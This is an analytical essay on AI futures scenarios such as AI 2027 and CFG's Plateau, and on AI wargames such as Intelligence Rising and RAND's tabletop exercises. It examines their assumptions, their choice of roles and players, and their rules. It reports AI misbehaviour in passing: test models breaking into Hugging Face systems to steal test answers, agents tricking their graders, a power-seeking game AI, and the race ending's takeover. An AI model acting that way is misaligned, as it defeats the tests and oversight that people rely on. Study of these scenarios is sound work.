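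Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the assumptions behind the date as well as the date itself. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also from April 2025, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people and institutions to adopt them. Adoption took decades for electricity because factories had to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

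For most of 2027 the story largely avoids the problem of slow adoption, because OpenBrain is the most important user of its own AI. Agent-3 can improve Agent-4 without approval from any hospital or ministry. Slow adoption would be a bigger problem in 2028, when the robot factories go up. AI 2027 responds that countries converted car plants to build aircraft and tanks in the Second World War, and that superintelligent managers would work faster. The wartime example shows that industry can change quickly under pressure, but those factories still took years to reach full output and had people to run them.

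AI 2027 includes some research bottlenecks. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, but overall progress is only 50 times faster because experiments still need computing power. Harms expects tighter bottlenecks, including the growing effort of managing so many AI workers. He nevertheless thinks the fourfold speed-up in March 2027 is only a slight overestimate, so a critic can find many faults in the timeline and still accept most of the scenario's explanation of how AI speeds up research.

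### One leader, and a rival close behind

AI 2027 uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario gives the company a clear lead because its authors expected the best AI research to go to whoever already had the best AI researchers, widening the gaps between companies. Harms calls the clear lead "very wrong" because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal from everybody, so followers keep catching up.

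The team's next scenarios moved towards his view. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. Such a short lead affects the October 2027 vote. A company well ahead of its American rivals mainly has to worry about China when it considers slowing down, but a company with a one-month lead could lose it to an American rival before its researchers finished their tests.

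China's theft of Agent-2 keeps the foreign rival close. At that point in the story China has about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, and without the theft it would fall further behind. The committee could then slow down without much risk of being overtaken, and it would face no dilemma. AI 2027 also presents the theft as plausible, on the grounds that no American AI project is on course to be secure against a determined state by 2027. It describes a method in which about 25 servers each leak 4 per cent of the model and the operation takes less than two hours.

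These details make the theft look feasible, but they are weak evidence that China would attempt it. Harms doubts that Chinese leaders would use up valuable spies on one model when they are content to follow closely behind. He adds that the theft hardly matters, because a Chinese push to merge its AI companies could alarm Washington just as much. He also thinks the merger might let China catch up or take the lead in algorithms by August 2027. In that case, an American committee could not assume it had a lead it could use to work on safety.

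### Whether anyone else can defend themselves

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario's race ending gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Most critics overlook this premise. A graphic on the AI 2027 site shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin finds it odd that people with such medicine would have no protection against a virus a year later.

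He estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of one and a half. Together they would cut it 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He believes this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or fewer and the disease would die out, but it would still spread after a tenfold cut. His claim holds only towards the top of his range, and a designed pathogen could be worse than measles.

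His case doesn't require perfect protection. An AI that already holds a strong position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing. Similarly, he expects that defenders with capable AI could find the security flaws in their own software before releasing it. People could also have an AI loyal to them check what more persuasive AIs tell them.

Buterin admits that these defences work only if the dominant AI doesn't control local security forces, can't disable everyone's systems at once and hasn't persuaded the public that defence is unnecessary. In the race ending, the AI has captured the government and the media, and the only comparable AI has joined it. Under those assumptions, the bioweapon would probably succeed whatever filters people had installed. The dispute is therefore more about whether one AI could get that far ahead of the others than about biology.

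Whether anyone can resist the leading AI affects policy. If nobody can, everything depends on making that AI safe, and spreading powerful models widely only adds danger. If others can keep up, wide access and local defences offer protection, and helping one company win the race becomes a risk. Buterin draws the second conclusion, though he agrees with the AI 2027 team that slowing down would help.

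### Who gets to decide

Both endings of AI 2027 follow from a decision made by a small group in one room. By October 2027 Congress has sent out subpoenas, European leaders have demanded a pause and a fifth of Americans consider AI the country's biggest problem, but they have no vote in it. AI 2027 predicts that so few people will decide because companies will keep their best models to themselves, leaving outsiders months behind. The AI Futures Project's summary points out that the people deciding would lose power if they slowed down. Harms expects less secrecy, since companies have to show off their models to attract staff and investors. Narayanan and Kapoor would add to the decision-makers all the organisations that choose for themselves whether to use a product.

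Events in July 2026 resembled the fork in some ways. AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development.

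As in AI 2027, a model's misconduct led people inside the industry to call for restraint. But the alarm came more than a year earlier than in the story, an outside company noticed the problem first, and the request went to governments. According to the experts Fortune cites, no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want rules that bind all of them at once and a way to verify compliance. That option is missing from the story in October 2027, when one committee votes on one company's model. Harms was too pessimistic in expecting only alignment researchers to care about incidents like this.

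### Why two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to imagine how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were. With two endings, readers may wrongly assume that these are the only possible outcomes or that both are equally likely, although the authors considered the race ending more likely.

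The team tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but gave up because it couldn't make the necessary international politics believable. The published ending therefore depends on luck. In it, researchers solve the problem in a few months, the Chinese AI is weak enough to accept a deal, and the committee doesn't abuse its power. Harms sees "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending, and Lifland agreed that OpenBrain could not have been confident of success. The team also says the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

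Harms sees a decent chance that superintelligence is still decades away, and he wants governments to make that likelier, so his criticism is not that humanity is bound to lose. Neither ending covers such a long delay, because superintelligence exists by the spring of 2028 in both. The reader can choose how the committee votes, but can't choose a world in which research stalls in 2026 or a treaty stops the race in 2027.

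The AI Futures Project has since written the missing branch. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that "AI 2040: Plan A" describes a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Even on this slower path, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A delays superintelligence by more than a decade and spreads power across more companies and countries. A policymaker who had read only AI 2027 might think that "slowing down" meant a few months of extra testing followed by rule by committee.

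### The forecasts so far

Some of the early predictions are precise enough to check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted in its footnotes that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. At the end of September, Anthropic reported 61 and 77 per cent for its new Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scenario had yearly spending on data centres doubling to $400 billion, and the four largest American builders had roughly that much capital spending in 2025. It valued OpenBrain at $1 trillion, while OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October. On these measures the predictions were somewhat too fast, but much closer than those of anyone who had expected progress to stop.

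Time horizons have also grown quickly, from about two hours to about 14 in a year, according to rough figures in the AXRP interview. That is one doubling roughly every four months, which fits the fast trend but doesn't show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. METR's tasks may soon be unable to show this, because the best models now complete most of them.

A good record for 2025 supports the authors' reading of existing trends, which they say they used to make the forecasts up to 2026. It gives much less support to the later forecasts, in which AI speeds up AI research. The theft, the superhuman coder and the vote all fall in 2027, so nobody can judge those forecasts as of December 2026.

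### Several scenarios instead of one

Many organisations avoid the problems of a single story by publishing several. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "Plateau", progress nearly stalls, which happens in neither ending of AI 2027. Developers run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. By late 2026 the largest models have almost stopped improving, although small, cheap ones spread widely.

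In early 2027, the leading company stakes its future on a training run five times larger than any before. In the first ending, the run disappoints. AI shares collapse, but useful products survive and people have time to adapt. In the second, the run succeeds, and four months later a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards in December, and automated hacking overwhelms small businesses and local governments.

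AI 2027 branches on a committee's decision, while Plateau branches on the result of an experiment. A reader of AI 2027 is likely to ask how to get the right people to vote the right way. Plateau offers no vote to influence, so its readers are more likely to ask which precautions would make sense whether the experiment succeeds or fails. Neither kind of branch is more realistic in general, but a writer who chooses one suggests what sort of response matters.

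The scenarios in a set also share premises. CFG ruled out an all-out arms race between the United States and China unless AI has begun to automate AI research, because it assumed that governments would otherwise have too little to fight over. So in Plateau, talk of an arms race has largely faded by early 2027. But governments can race because of what they expect a technology to do, and may find out only later that it can't do it. Anyone testing a policy against the set would find no scenario that combines slow AI progress with fierce rivalry.

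Another exclusion was probably accidental. CFG discarded futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and there is no treaty. It considered these conditions contradictory, which they are if the leader is American, but they can all hold if the leader is Chinese. By CFG's own definitions, the set therefore excludes any future in which a Chinese company leads by at least a year and there is no treaty.

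Some conclusions also result from how the scenarios were selected. One of CFG's main takeaways is that futures without disruption are unlikely, because existing AI can already change work and culture. But CFG picked factors for their power to change major decisions, and scenarios partly for being thought-provoking, so an uneventful future had little chance of being included. The absence of such a future from the set therefore doesn't strengthen CFG's argument.

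The British government also has five AI scenarios for 2030, which CFG cites as a precedent for its method, and one is titled "AI Disappoints". Neither body offered its scenarios as predictions, though a reader of both sets could conclude that experts give stalled progress a one-in-five chance. The number of stories given to each outcome reflects what the organisers thought worth preparing for. An unlikely but dangerous future may get three stories, while a very likely one gets one because there is little to explain.

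In experiments on consumer choice, people often favour an option more when it lies between two extremes. Scenario planners have long suspected that readers similarly treat the middle future as the forecast. How strongly this affects readers of AI scenarios is uncertain, but an organiser could exploit it without stating anything false. A briefing based on the AI Futures Project's own stories would have superintelligence arriving in December 2027, April 2028 or 2040, which makes April 2028 look moderate. If the briefing replaced the race ending with Plateau's quiet winter, in which there is no sign of superintelligence, 2040 would look moderate instead, even though the evidence about AI had not changed.

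## Choosing the roles and the people who play them

The writer of a scenario decides what everyone in it does. The organisers of an exercise choose which actors become roles, let players decide what those actors do, and control the rest themselves. In the stolen-model crisis, the copy runs on rented servers in another country, whose government could cut the power, seize the machines or sell access to them. If nobody plays that government, it does only what the facilitator thinks of, and a facilitator busy with three other rooms may overlook it.

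### Who gets a seat

Most AI exercises include the same few actors. In Intelligence Rising, two of the four teams play the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, which have included Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. RAND's government exercises usually have roles only for the heads of American departments and agencies.

Actors whom no player represents appear only as dice rolls or announcements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes a game in which a dice roll every second turn represents American voters, and the facilitator takes account of factors such as foreign interference or unrest over unemployment. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, another roll can represent opposition in Congress or the company's legal challenge. No player has to decide, as a judge, whether the nationalisation is lawful,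 and no player can organise the unemployed.

Real workers can do more than shift the odds of an election. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* lists labour among the groups whose choices over the next few years will determine who gains from AI. American employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI by June 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, although some may be using AI as an excuse to undo earlier overhiring. In a wargame, a union team could strike, bargain over automation or back a candidate, but without such a team these things happen only if the organisers schedule them.

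Intelligence Rising has a small cast for a serious reason. Its designers tried extra teams in the early, free-form sessions. Actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had very few moves and tended not to affect the outcome much. If power over AI is that concentrated, four teams may be enough. Every additional team also slows the game down.

But those sessions only measured how much the extra actors mattered in a game about who develops the most advanced AI. A court or a union might have little effect on that but a large effect on who profits or who loses a job. The facilitator also had to judge what an extra team's moves achieved, and one who believed that courts were powerless would probably have judged that a court's moves achieved nothing.

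A short list of roles can also leave out an actor who later becomes central. The designers gave Microsoft a team mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. OpenAI itself had no team. By 2024 the designers acknowledged that start-ups were building the most innovative AI, though start-ups appeared in their game only as outside shocks. They also said that Mistral and Meta, which publish models for anyone to download, were hard to represent. A team playing an open-source company could give away technology that the other four teams were trying to steal from each other.

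Governments outside the two leading AI powers seldom get a role unless they host the exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members in a crisis involving AI. In an American exercise, these countries would normally be grouped together as "allies", and the facilitator would decide when they agreed or objected.

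Organisers in other fields have managed to include courts and the public. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes an account of five exercises on how a second Trump administration might abuse its powers and who could stop it. The roles included the judiciary, Congress, state and local governments, the news media and parts of civil society. The 175 participants included former governors and generals, labour leaders, faith leaders and grassroots activists. The average was 35 people per exercise, at least twice as many as in a typical RAND session. The subject also made the wider cast hard to avoid, since nobody can study checks on a president without including the institutions that provide them. The absence of courts and the public is less obvious to an organiser who asks what the National Security Council should recommend.

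### Writing a rival's goals

Players usually get a role card or a short briefing about who they are and what they want. Suppose the foreign government's card in the stolen-model crisis reads "Get the model working before the Americans can stop you". Its player will probably refuse to give the copy back, and the after-action report may conclude that the rival was unwilling to negotiate, when the card had already decided that. The same player would have opened talks if the card had read "Use the model to win trade concessions, and avoid a war". Hogan and Brennen's AI hawks went to war far more often than their doves because of such instructions.

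A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises has published an account of both. In the first game, the American government was much more competent and much more worried about AI takeover than the participant expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second game, called "Optimal China", China was the cautious and competent government, and it considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won that game easily.

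The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, it can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of AI takeover, so China benefits from almost any deal that guarantees it a share of the future. When China proposes a pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't take the risk seriously. Even if China leads on safety and puts all its resources into catching up on computing power, it can still be in a weak position.

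This argument is useful, and anyone can examine it without playing the game, but it rests on premises. The United States was ahead because the organisers started it there, and in the second game its leaders ignored the risk because their role required it. The scenario also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to change anyone's mind. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so another player with the same card might have done better.

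Some of the result may also have come from actors with little or no representation among the players. In the first game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. If the facilitator, rather than a player, spoke for Brazil, that fear was the facilitator's opinion of Brazilian foreign policy rather than a finding of the game, and it helped decide who won.

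A player also controlled the AIs and drew their goals from a set of safe, dangerous and mixed possibilities. In "Optimal China", the draw produced an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. It gained a lot of influence by advising people in conflict with each other. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive, and a game can't settle that question because somebody has to decide whether the persuasion works.

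A reader of the account objected that a handful of AIs was too few, because the future would contain thousands or millions of them, with separate goals depending on their instructions. Someone involved in the game replied that the five largest groups of AIs had controlled around 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the rest could be treated as minor. The general public had access to the best models for part of the game, and this didn't change the outcome much. Using one player for all the AIs is a reasonable shortcut if a few large groups dominate, but leaves out a great deal otherwise.

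Two sessions are weak evidence that the roles affected the outcome. If the roles had no influence and each game were a coin toss, the two would still end differently half the time. The games also differed in more than one way. China's brief in the second included stopping American dominance, which doesn't mirror what the American government wanted in the first. The players and the AI's goals may also have changed, although the goals matter less once everyone has agreed to pause.

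The two sessions also cover only two of the four combinations needed for a proper comparison, which are a cautious America, a cautious China, both or neither. Without a game in which neither government is cautious, nobody can tell whether a cautious China helped, perhaps by delaying the humans' defeat. An organiser could test this by fixing the AI's goals and the starting date and repeating each combination with new players. If four runs with a cautious America all went well and four with a cautious China all went badly, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because chance would divide four good and four bad outcomes that cleanly, in either direction, only about once in 35 times.

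The sessions can suggest a mechanism that someone hadn't considered, and the point about bargaining power may be one, but they can't show that a cautious America is likely. That matters because the first game resembled the plan that the AI Futures Project recommends. The project's *AI 2040*, which drew partly on tabletop exercises, presents the plan as a "positive vision" of how humanity avoids catastrophe. A game that begins with the president the plan needs can test whether other countries would go along with that president, but it can't show how to get one.

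### When business and civil society get the seats

RAND has also used the same method with different roles. In its Business and Civil Society scenario, which it reported on in April 2026, players act as leaders of companies and civic organisations. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines these games with those from another scenario, Economic Crisis. The 26 games across both scenarios took place between April 2025 and May 2026, with participants from government, business and civil society.

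Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and that existing safety nets might be inadequate. These concerns are quite different from the technical and planning needs that players named in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. A wider cast may be more likely than a group of security officials to notice unemployment, but this contrast alone doesn't establish that.

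The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the crisis changed along with the players. An economic crisis leads any group to discuss jobs, just as a robot insurgency leads any group to discuss infrastructure. The phrase "nearly every game" gives the conclusion some support, because unless almost all of the 26 games used the Economic Crisis scenario, the worry about jobs must have come up in the other scenario too. But a game about business and civil society probably also raised the subject in its briefing. RAND could separate the two effects by giving the same crisis and briefing to a group of national security principals and a group of business and civic leaders. The two-hour format would make this fairly cheap.

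The choice of roles has a more certain effect on who receives the advice. RAND's government exercises end with a recommendation to the president, so a player who thinks that insurers or newspapers should act first has no way to recommend it. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) could address those other actors in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They used published research, interviews with practitioners and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises to examine what companies and civic groups can do about the risks of advanced AI.

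Their framing still limits the role civil society can play. They start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and look for ways other organisations can fill the gaps. A charity that tests models for dangerous flaws fits this well. A union that wants to stop its employer from using the models at all fits less well, since it would be fighting a company that the exercise treats as a partner in managing risk. An organiser who includes civil society can still use a single line in the briefing to decide which side it takes.

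### The players of Intelligence Rising

The makers of Intelligence Rising have published more about their players than most organisers have. They reviewed 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

| Who played | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and other NGOs | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
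| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other groups | 3 |

Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Groups found the game mostly by word of mouth, which kept it among people already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. The designers describe the typical player as younger, better educated and better off than average, and from Europe or North America.

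All five conferences were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people consider AI a leading danger to humanity. These conferences probably supplied between a quarter and almost half of all the players, even though they hosted only five of the 43 games. Conference games had between 20 and 60 players, while the others usually had 8 to 12.

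Most groups also had some expertise, with at least 39 games including people who worked or were training in AI development or AI governance. In at least 10 of these games, more than half of the players worked in these fields. In 15 more, over half were training to do so, and another 14 had at least a couple of players who worked or trained in them. The designers think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It may have, but the facilitators who judged the realism came from the same field as the experts.

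Many players, mainly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western actors than China or a Chinese AI company. The facilitators add that confidence may not mean accuracy, so a comfortable portrayal of the White House could also be wrong. Even American citizens found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

The choice of roles and players affects some of the most striking results. According to the facilitators, China in their games acts fairly rationally and consistently to reduce existential risk, and is often more predictable than the United States. Chinese companies in the games work so closely with their government that the two teams behave like one. The facilitators, who live in the UK and the US, say that years of running the game made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an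 agreement protects the autonomy of Western states.

These findings describe how a mostly Western group with an unusual interest in AI risk imagines the Chinese leadership. A player who cares about AI safety and knows little about Chinese politics may well play a Chinese leader as a sensible technocrat. Similarly, the observation that a Republican win in an American election tends to wreck agreements depends on how the players chose to portray a Republican president, and the facilitators say that the portrayals varied a lot. Players from Beijing might have portrayed China very differently, or in the same way. Until someone runs games with them, these results give little reason to change one's mind about the real China.

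In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to hold back the most advanced systems at the last moment. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players were worried about AI. Some games did include an earlier pause, but at the end, the role of a company in a race seems to have influenced players more than their own beliefs did.

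### What changes when different people play

People with the same role card and the same briefing can still want different things. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which describes RAND's exercise about a race to build AGI, found that recommendations depended on how players defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that technical people concentrated on capabilities and breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought more about institutions and markets. An organiser who invites mainly engineers will get a game that concentrates on engineering, and might then report that the players considered technical breakthroughs decisive.

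Experiments outside AI give some idea of which differences between players matter. Dominic Johnson and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), had men and women play the leaders of rival countries in a crisis. Players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women on average and attacked more often. Higher testosterone was associated with higher expectations of success across the whole group, but not among men or women separately, so the experiment couldn't distinguish its influence from that of other sex differences. Even so, the same crisis exercise may turn out more warlike with twelve men than with six men and six women.

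Seniority can also make players less willing to compromise. For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 people from policy and business who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They played a bargaining game in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The experienced players rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and those with the most experience demanded even more. Students playing a treaty negotiation might therefore reach agreement too easily.

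Other evidence suggests that the gap between leaders and everyone else is smaller than people assume. Joshua Kertzer, in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary citizens. The two groups mostly responded similarly. Where their opinions differed, it was often because elites are older, richer and more often male, rather than because they know more about the subject.

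These two results are more compatible than they seem, because Kertzer compared how much people changed their decisions when the experimenter changed the situation, while LeVeck and colleagues compared how people behaved in one fixed situation. Students may be too willing to accept a bad deal and still react to a threat as diplomats do. An organiser's choice of players therefore matters more when the result is a level, such as "four groups out of ten went to war", than when it is a comparison, such as "groups went to war more often when they didn't know who the thief was".

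Nationality may matter more than either. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues, reports a cooperation experiment with comparable groups in 16 places around the world. Players could contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish each other. In some places they punished almost only low contributors, but in others they also punished generous ones, which made cooperation much harder to sustain. The experiment involved small sums and strangers, so it isn't direct evidence of how governments behave. Still, its results make it risky to generalize about how "players" respond to an AI race from 34 games in Europe and the United States and one in Singapore.

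Experts are also poor at predicting what other people will do. In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts and novices to read about eight real conflicts and predict the decisions that the parties made. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing, yet the experts were confident. A retired American diplomat who plays China's president knows a lot about China, but this is weak evidence that the diplomat's moves are ones China would make.

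### People who are present but don't speak

People invited to an exercise may still not speak up. Rank and gender affect who speaks in scenario workshops, even when the organisers use techniques meant to give everyone an equal say. A hospital nurse sitting across from a deputy minister may have the same voting card and still keep quiet about the minister's plan, in which case the after-action report will record that the group agreed.

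Cornwall (2003) similarly argued in *Whose Voices?* that development programmes that promised full participation could in practice follow the interests of particular men or women and leave out the people with the least power. The person chosen as a "community representative" is often someone who already finds it easiest to speak.

It may help to conceal participants' status, for instance by using only first names and role titles, and to ask everyone to write down ideas alone before the discussion begins. A pilot experiment with small groups gave some support to both measures, but it was small and wasn't an AI exercise. Status can't be concealed when participants know each other, as senior officials in one capital usually do, but they can still write their ideas down first. In the stolen-model crisis, players could hand in their preferred first move before anyone speaks, and the facilitator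 could read the moves out without names. The notes would record what players wanted before the most senior person gave an opinion.

Scenario researchers have more experience with this problem in Africa, where projects often bring farmers and officials together to discuss land or water. *Participatory futures thinking in the African context of sustainability challenges* (Johansson, 2021) reviewed 23 such studies from the previous ten years. The average workshop had 27 participants. Most projects mixed people with very different amounts of power and aimed for a future they could all accept.

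Johansson doubts that this is good practice. When a ministry and a group of herders look for a compromise, the ministry tends to get more of what it wants, and the agreed future stays close to the present. The herders' presence then makes the shared vision look more legitimate. Only one of the 23 studies, on land use in a Kenyan plain, deliberately left out powerful actors. A project in Morocco held separate workshops first, because the groups had conflicting views and unequal power, and later brought everyone together to exchange what they had worked out.

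Participants could also lose influence after they had spoken. In a study in Mozambique, district officials had a chance to comment on the results, but village officials did not. In another project, farmers described how they wanted to keep livestock in future, and livestock experts then adjusted these visions to make them "more realistic". The experts may well have been right, but readers could no longer see which parts of the vision had come from the farmers.

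Johansson used two established scales to grade how fully people took part, ranging from token consultation to projects that participants start and run themselves. The scales don't account for who was included. A study of fisheries and climate change that involved only experts from governments, NGOs and research institutes got the same grade as one that included farmers and associations of women and disabled people, because everyone involved took part fully in both. An AI exercise can likewise be lively, open and fair to all its players without including anyone who will live with the results.

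Johansson's remedy is to let marginalised people develop their visions without the powerful in the room. The argument is plausible, but the studies can't show that it works, because hardly any of the researchers checked what happened to the participants afterwards. In the Moroccan project, the local agriculture office couldn't oppose a 200-hectare development that its ministry wanted, even though the office had taken part and supported the shared vision. Participants in three other workshops, in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and Malawi, gave their priorities before and after. They said they had learned a lot, but none seemed to have changed their priorities.

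### Experts or a wider group?

AI exercises tend to invite the same kinds of people, particularly when the exercises are close to government. Sunnylands' *Disruptive Geopolitical Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a retreat with RAND that included a crisis exercise and brought together senior national security officials, executives from large and small AI organisations, academics and think-tank leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar group of senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts at RAND's exercise on an AI-generated virus.

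There are good reasons for this. A Treasury official knows which sanctions could take effect by Friday and which need a vote in Congress. Without such a person, a group can spend forty minutes on a measure that no government has the power to take. If the purpose is to evaluate an official response plan, the players have to be the officials who would carry it out, because the exercise is meant to find the mistakes they would make. They are also best placed to fix the plan afterward.

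The case for experts weakens when the purpose is to explore a problem or find new options, because experts in one field tend to share assumptions about what is possible, which the organiser wants to get past. The word "expert" is also too narrow. A ward nurse knows how many hours a hospital can run on paper records, and a system administrator at a small company knows that nobody will read the government's warning. Neither would be on a list of AI experts, and a national security team could easily get both facts wrong.

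Wider participation has drawbacks that its supporters sometimes overlook. People who are new to the subject need longer briefings, and longer briefings contain more of the organisers' assumptions. Experts can dispute those assumptions, but a player who first heard about AI takeover an hour earlier doesn't know enough to do so. Members of the public who repeat what they have just heard would add legitimacy to the organisers' view but very little information.

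The organiser could avoid much of this conflict by running separate sessions. The stolen-model crisis could run once with security officials, once with AI engineers and once with hospital staff, patients and union representatives, all with the same opening events. Each group would play in its own roles and hand in its recommendations before seeing the others'. At RAND's pace, the three sessions would take about six hours of play and 30 to 48 people, roughly as many as took part in each of the American exercises on presidential power. If all three groups asked for a public register of stolen models, that would show the idea doesn't depend on one profession's habits. The comparison could also reveal proposals missing from the officials' report, such as a legal right to switch suppliers that only the patients request. A joint session could then deal with the disagreements, using each group's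 written answers.

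## Setting the rules and judging the moves

Suppose the officials, engineers and patients in the stolen-model crisis all ask for a public register of stolen models. In a wargame, the players choose that move, but the rules and the judge determine whether companies report thefts honestly, how long the register takes to set up and whether it leads anyone to the missing copy.

### How Intelligence Rising works

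Intelligence Rising is unusually easy to examine because *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports both the outcomes that kept recurring and the rules that affect them. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything a player can describe, and separately divides its AI research effort among projects. All four teams commit before learning what the others have done, and a team may keep either decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' decisions at once, with the help of four numbers for each team: soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget.

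Research follows a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances make others possible. The version used from 2020 to 2024 has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in ever more complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to "radically transformative AI", which the designers compare to farming or the steam engine. New applications bring harmful side effects, called "concerns", which players can spend actions to reduce. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everyone loses. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

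Each rule makes some kinds of play easier and others harder:

| Rule | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Two policy actions a turn | Big, dramatic measures | Routine work, such as inspections |
| A separate research allocation | Technical progress, which uses up no policy action | Holding back while others advance |
| Secret moves, resolved together | Theft, cheating and surprise | Reassuring a rival before it acts |
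| A technology tree drawn in advance | Planning a run at the top level | Research the designers didn't foresee |
| Scores for power and money | Building up strength | Using influence that has no score, such as a court's authority |
| Separate victory conditions | Competing until the danger is obvious | Accepting a rival's success |
| A facilitator who resolves free-form moves | Trying any idea | Knowing beforehand what an idea will achieve |

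The limit on policy actions has a large effect. A game that covers ten to fourteen years has five to seven turns, and the American government gets ten to fourteen actions in total. A company can advance its research every turn, while the government has to choose between regulating it, guarding against theft and negotiating with China. The designers wanted the limit to represent scarce attention, which is a real constraint on presidents. But a real government also has thousands of officials who keep inspecting and licensing while the president is busy with other things.

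The designers also made technology advance faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to think that progress might be quicker than they had expected. They also chose a shorter timetable to keep world politics fairly familiar until the end of the game. They did not mean to convince anyone that the timetable was accurate. But AI then advanced faster than they and many other forecasters had expected, and to their "chagrin", the timetable proved closer to events than they had thought it would.

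That record supports the game's pace up to 2024, but it doesn't test the top of the technology tree, where players meet the AI that usually decides the game. The assumed pace also shapes the results whether or not it is accurate. At this speed, a government that spends one turn on an election may find that companies have moved up a level.

### What kept happening, and why

The three facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns in their 43 games. In the games, technology companies race each other, and governments form blocs with the companies from their own country. Somebody steals a leading model or the secrets behind it, and in quite a few games the side that is behind attacks the leader. Governments react late. Cooperation is rare and usually initiated by a state, which nationalises a company or partners with it.

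The finding that governments fall behind companies is the clearest case of a game's results repeating an assumption in its rules. The facilitators report that in most games the companies' progress outpaces governments' ability to plan for it. They also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early. In one example they give, a score for global stability falls from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

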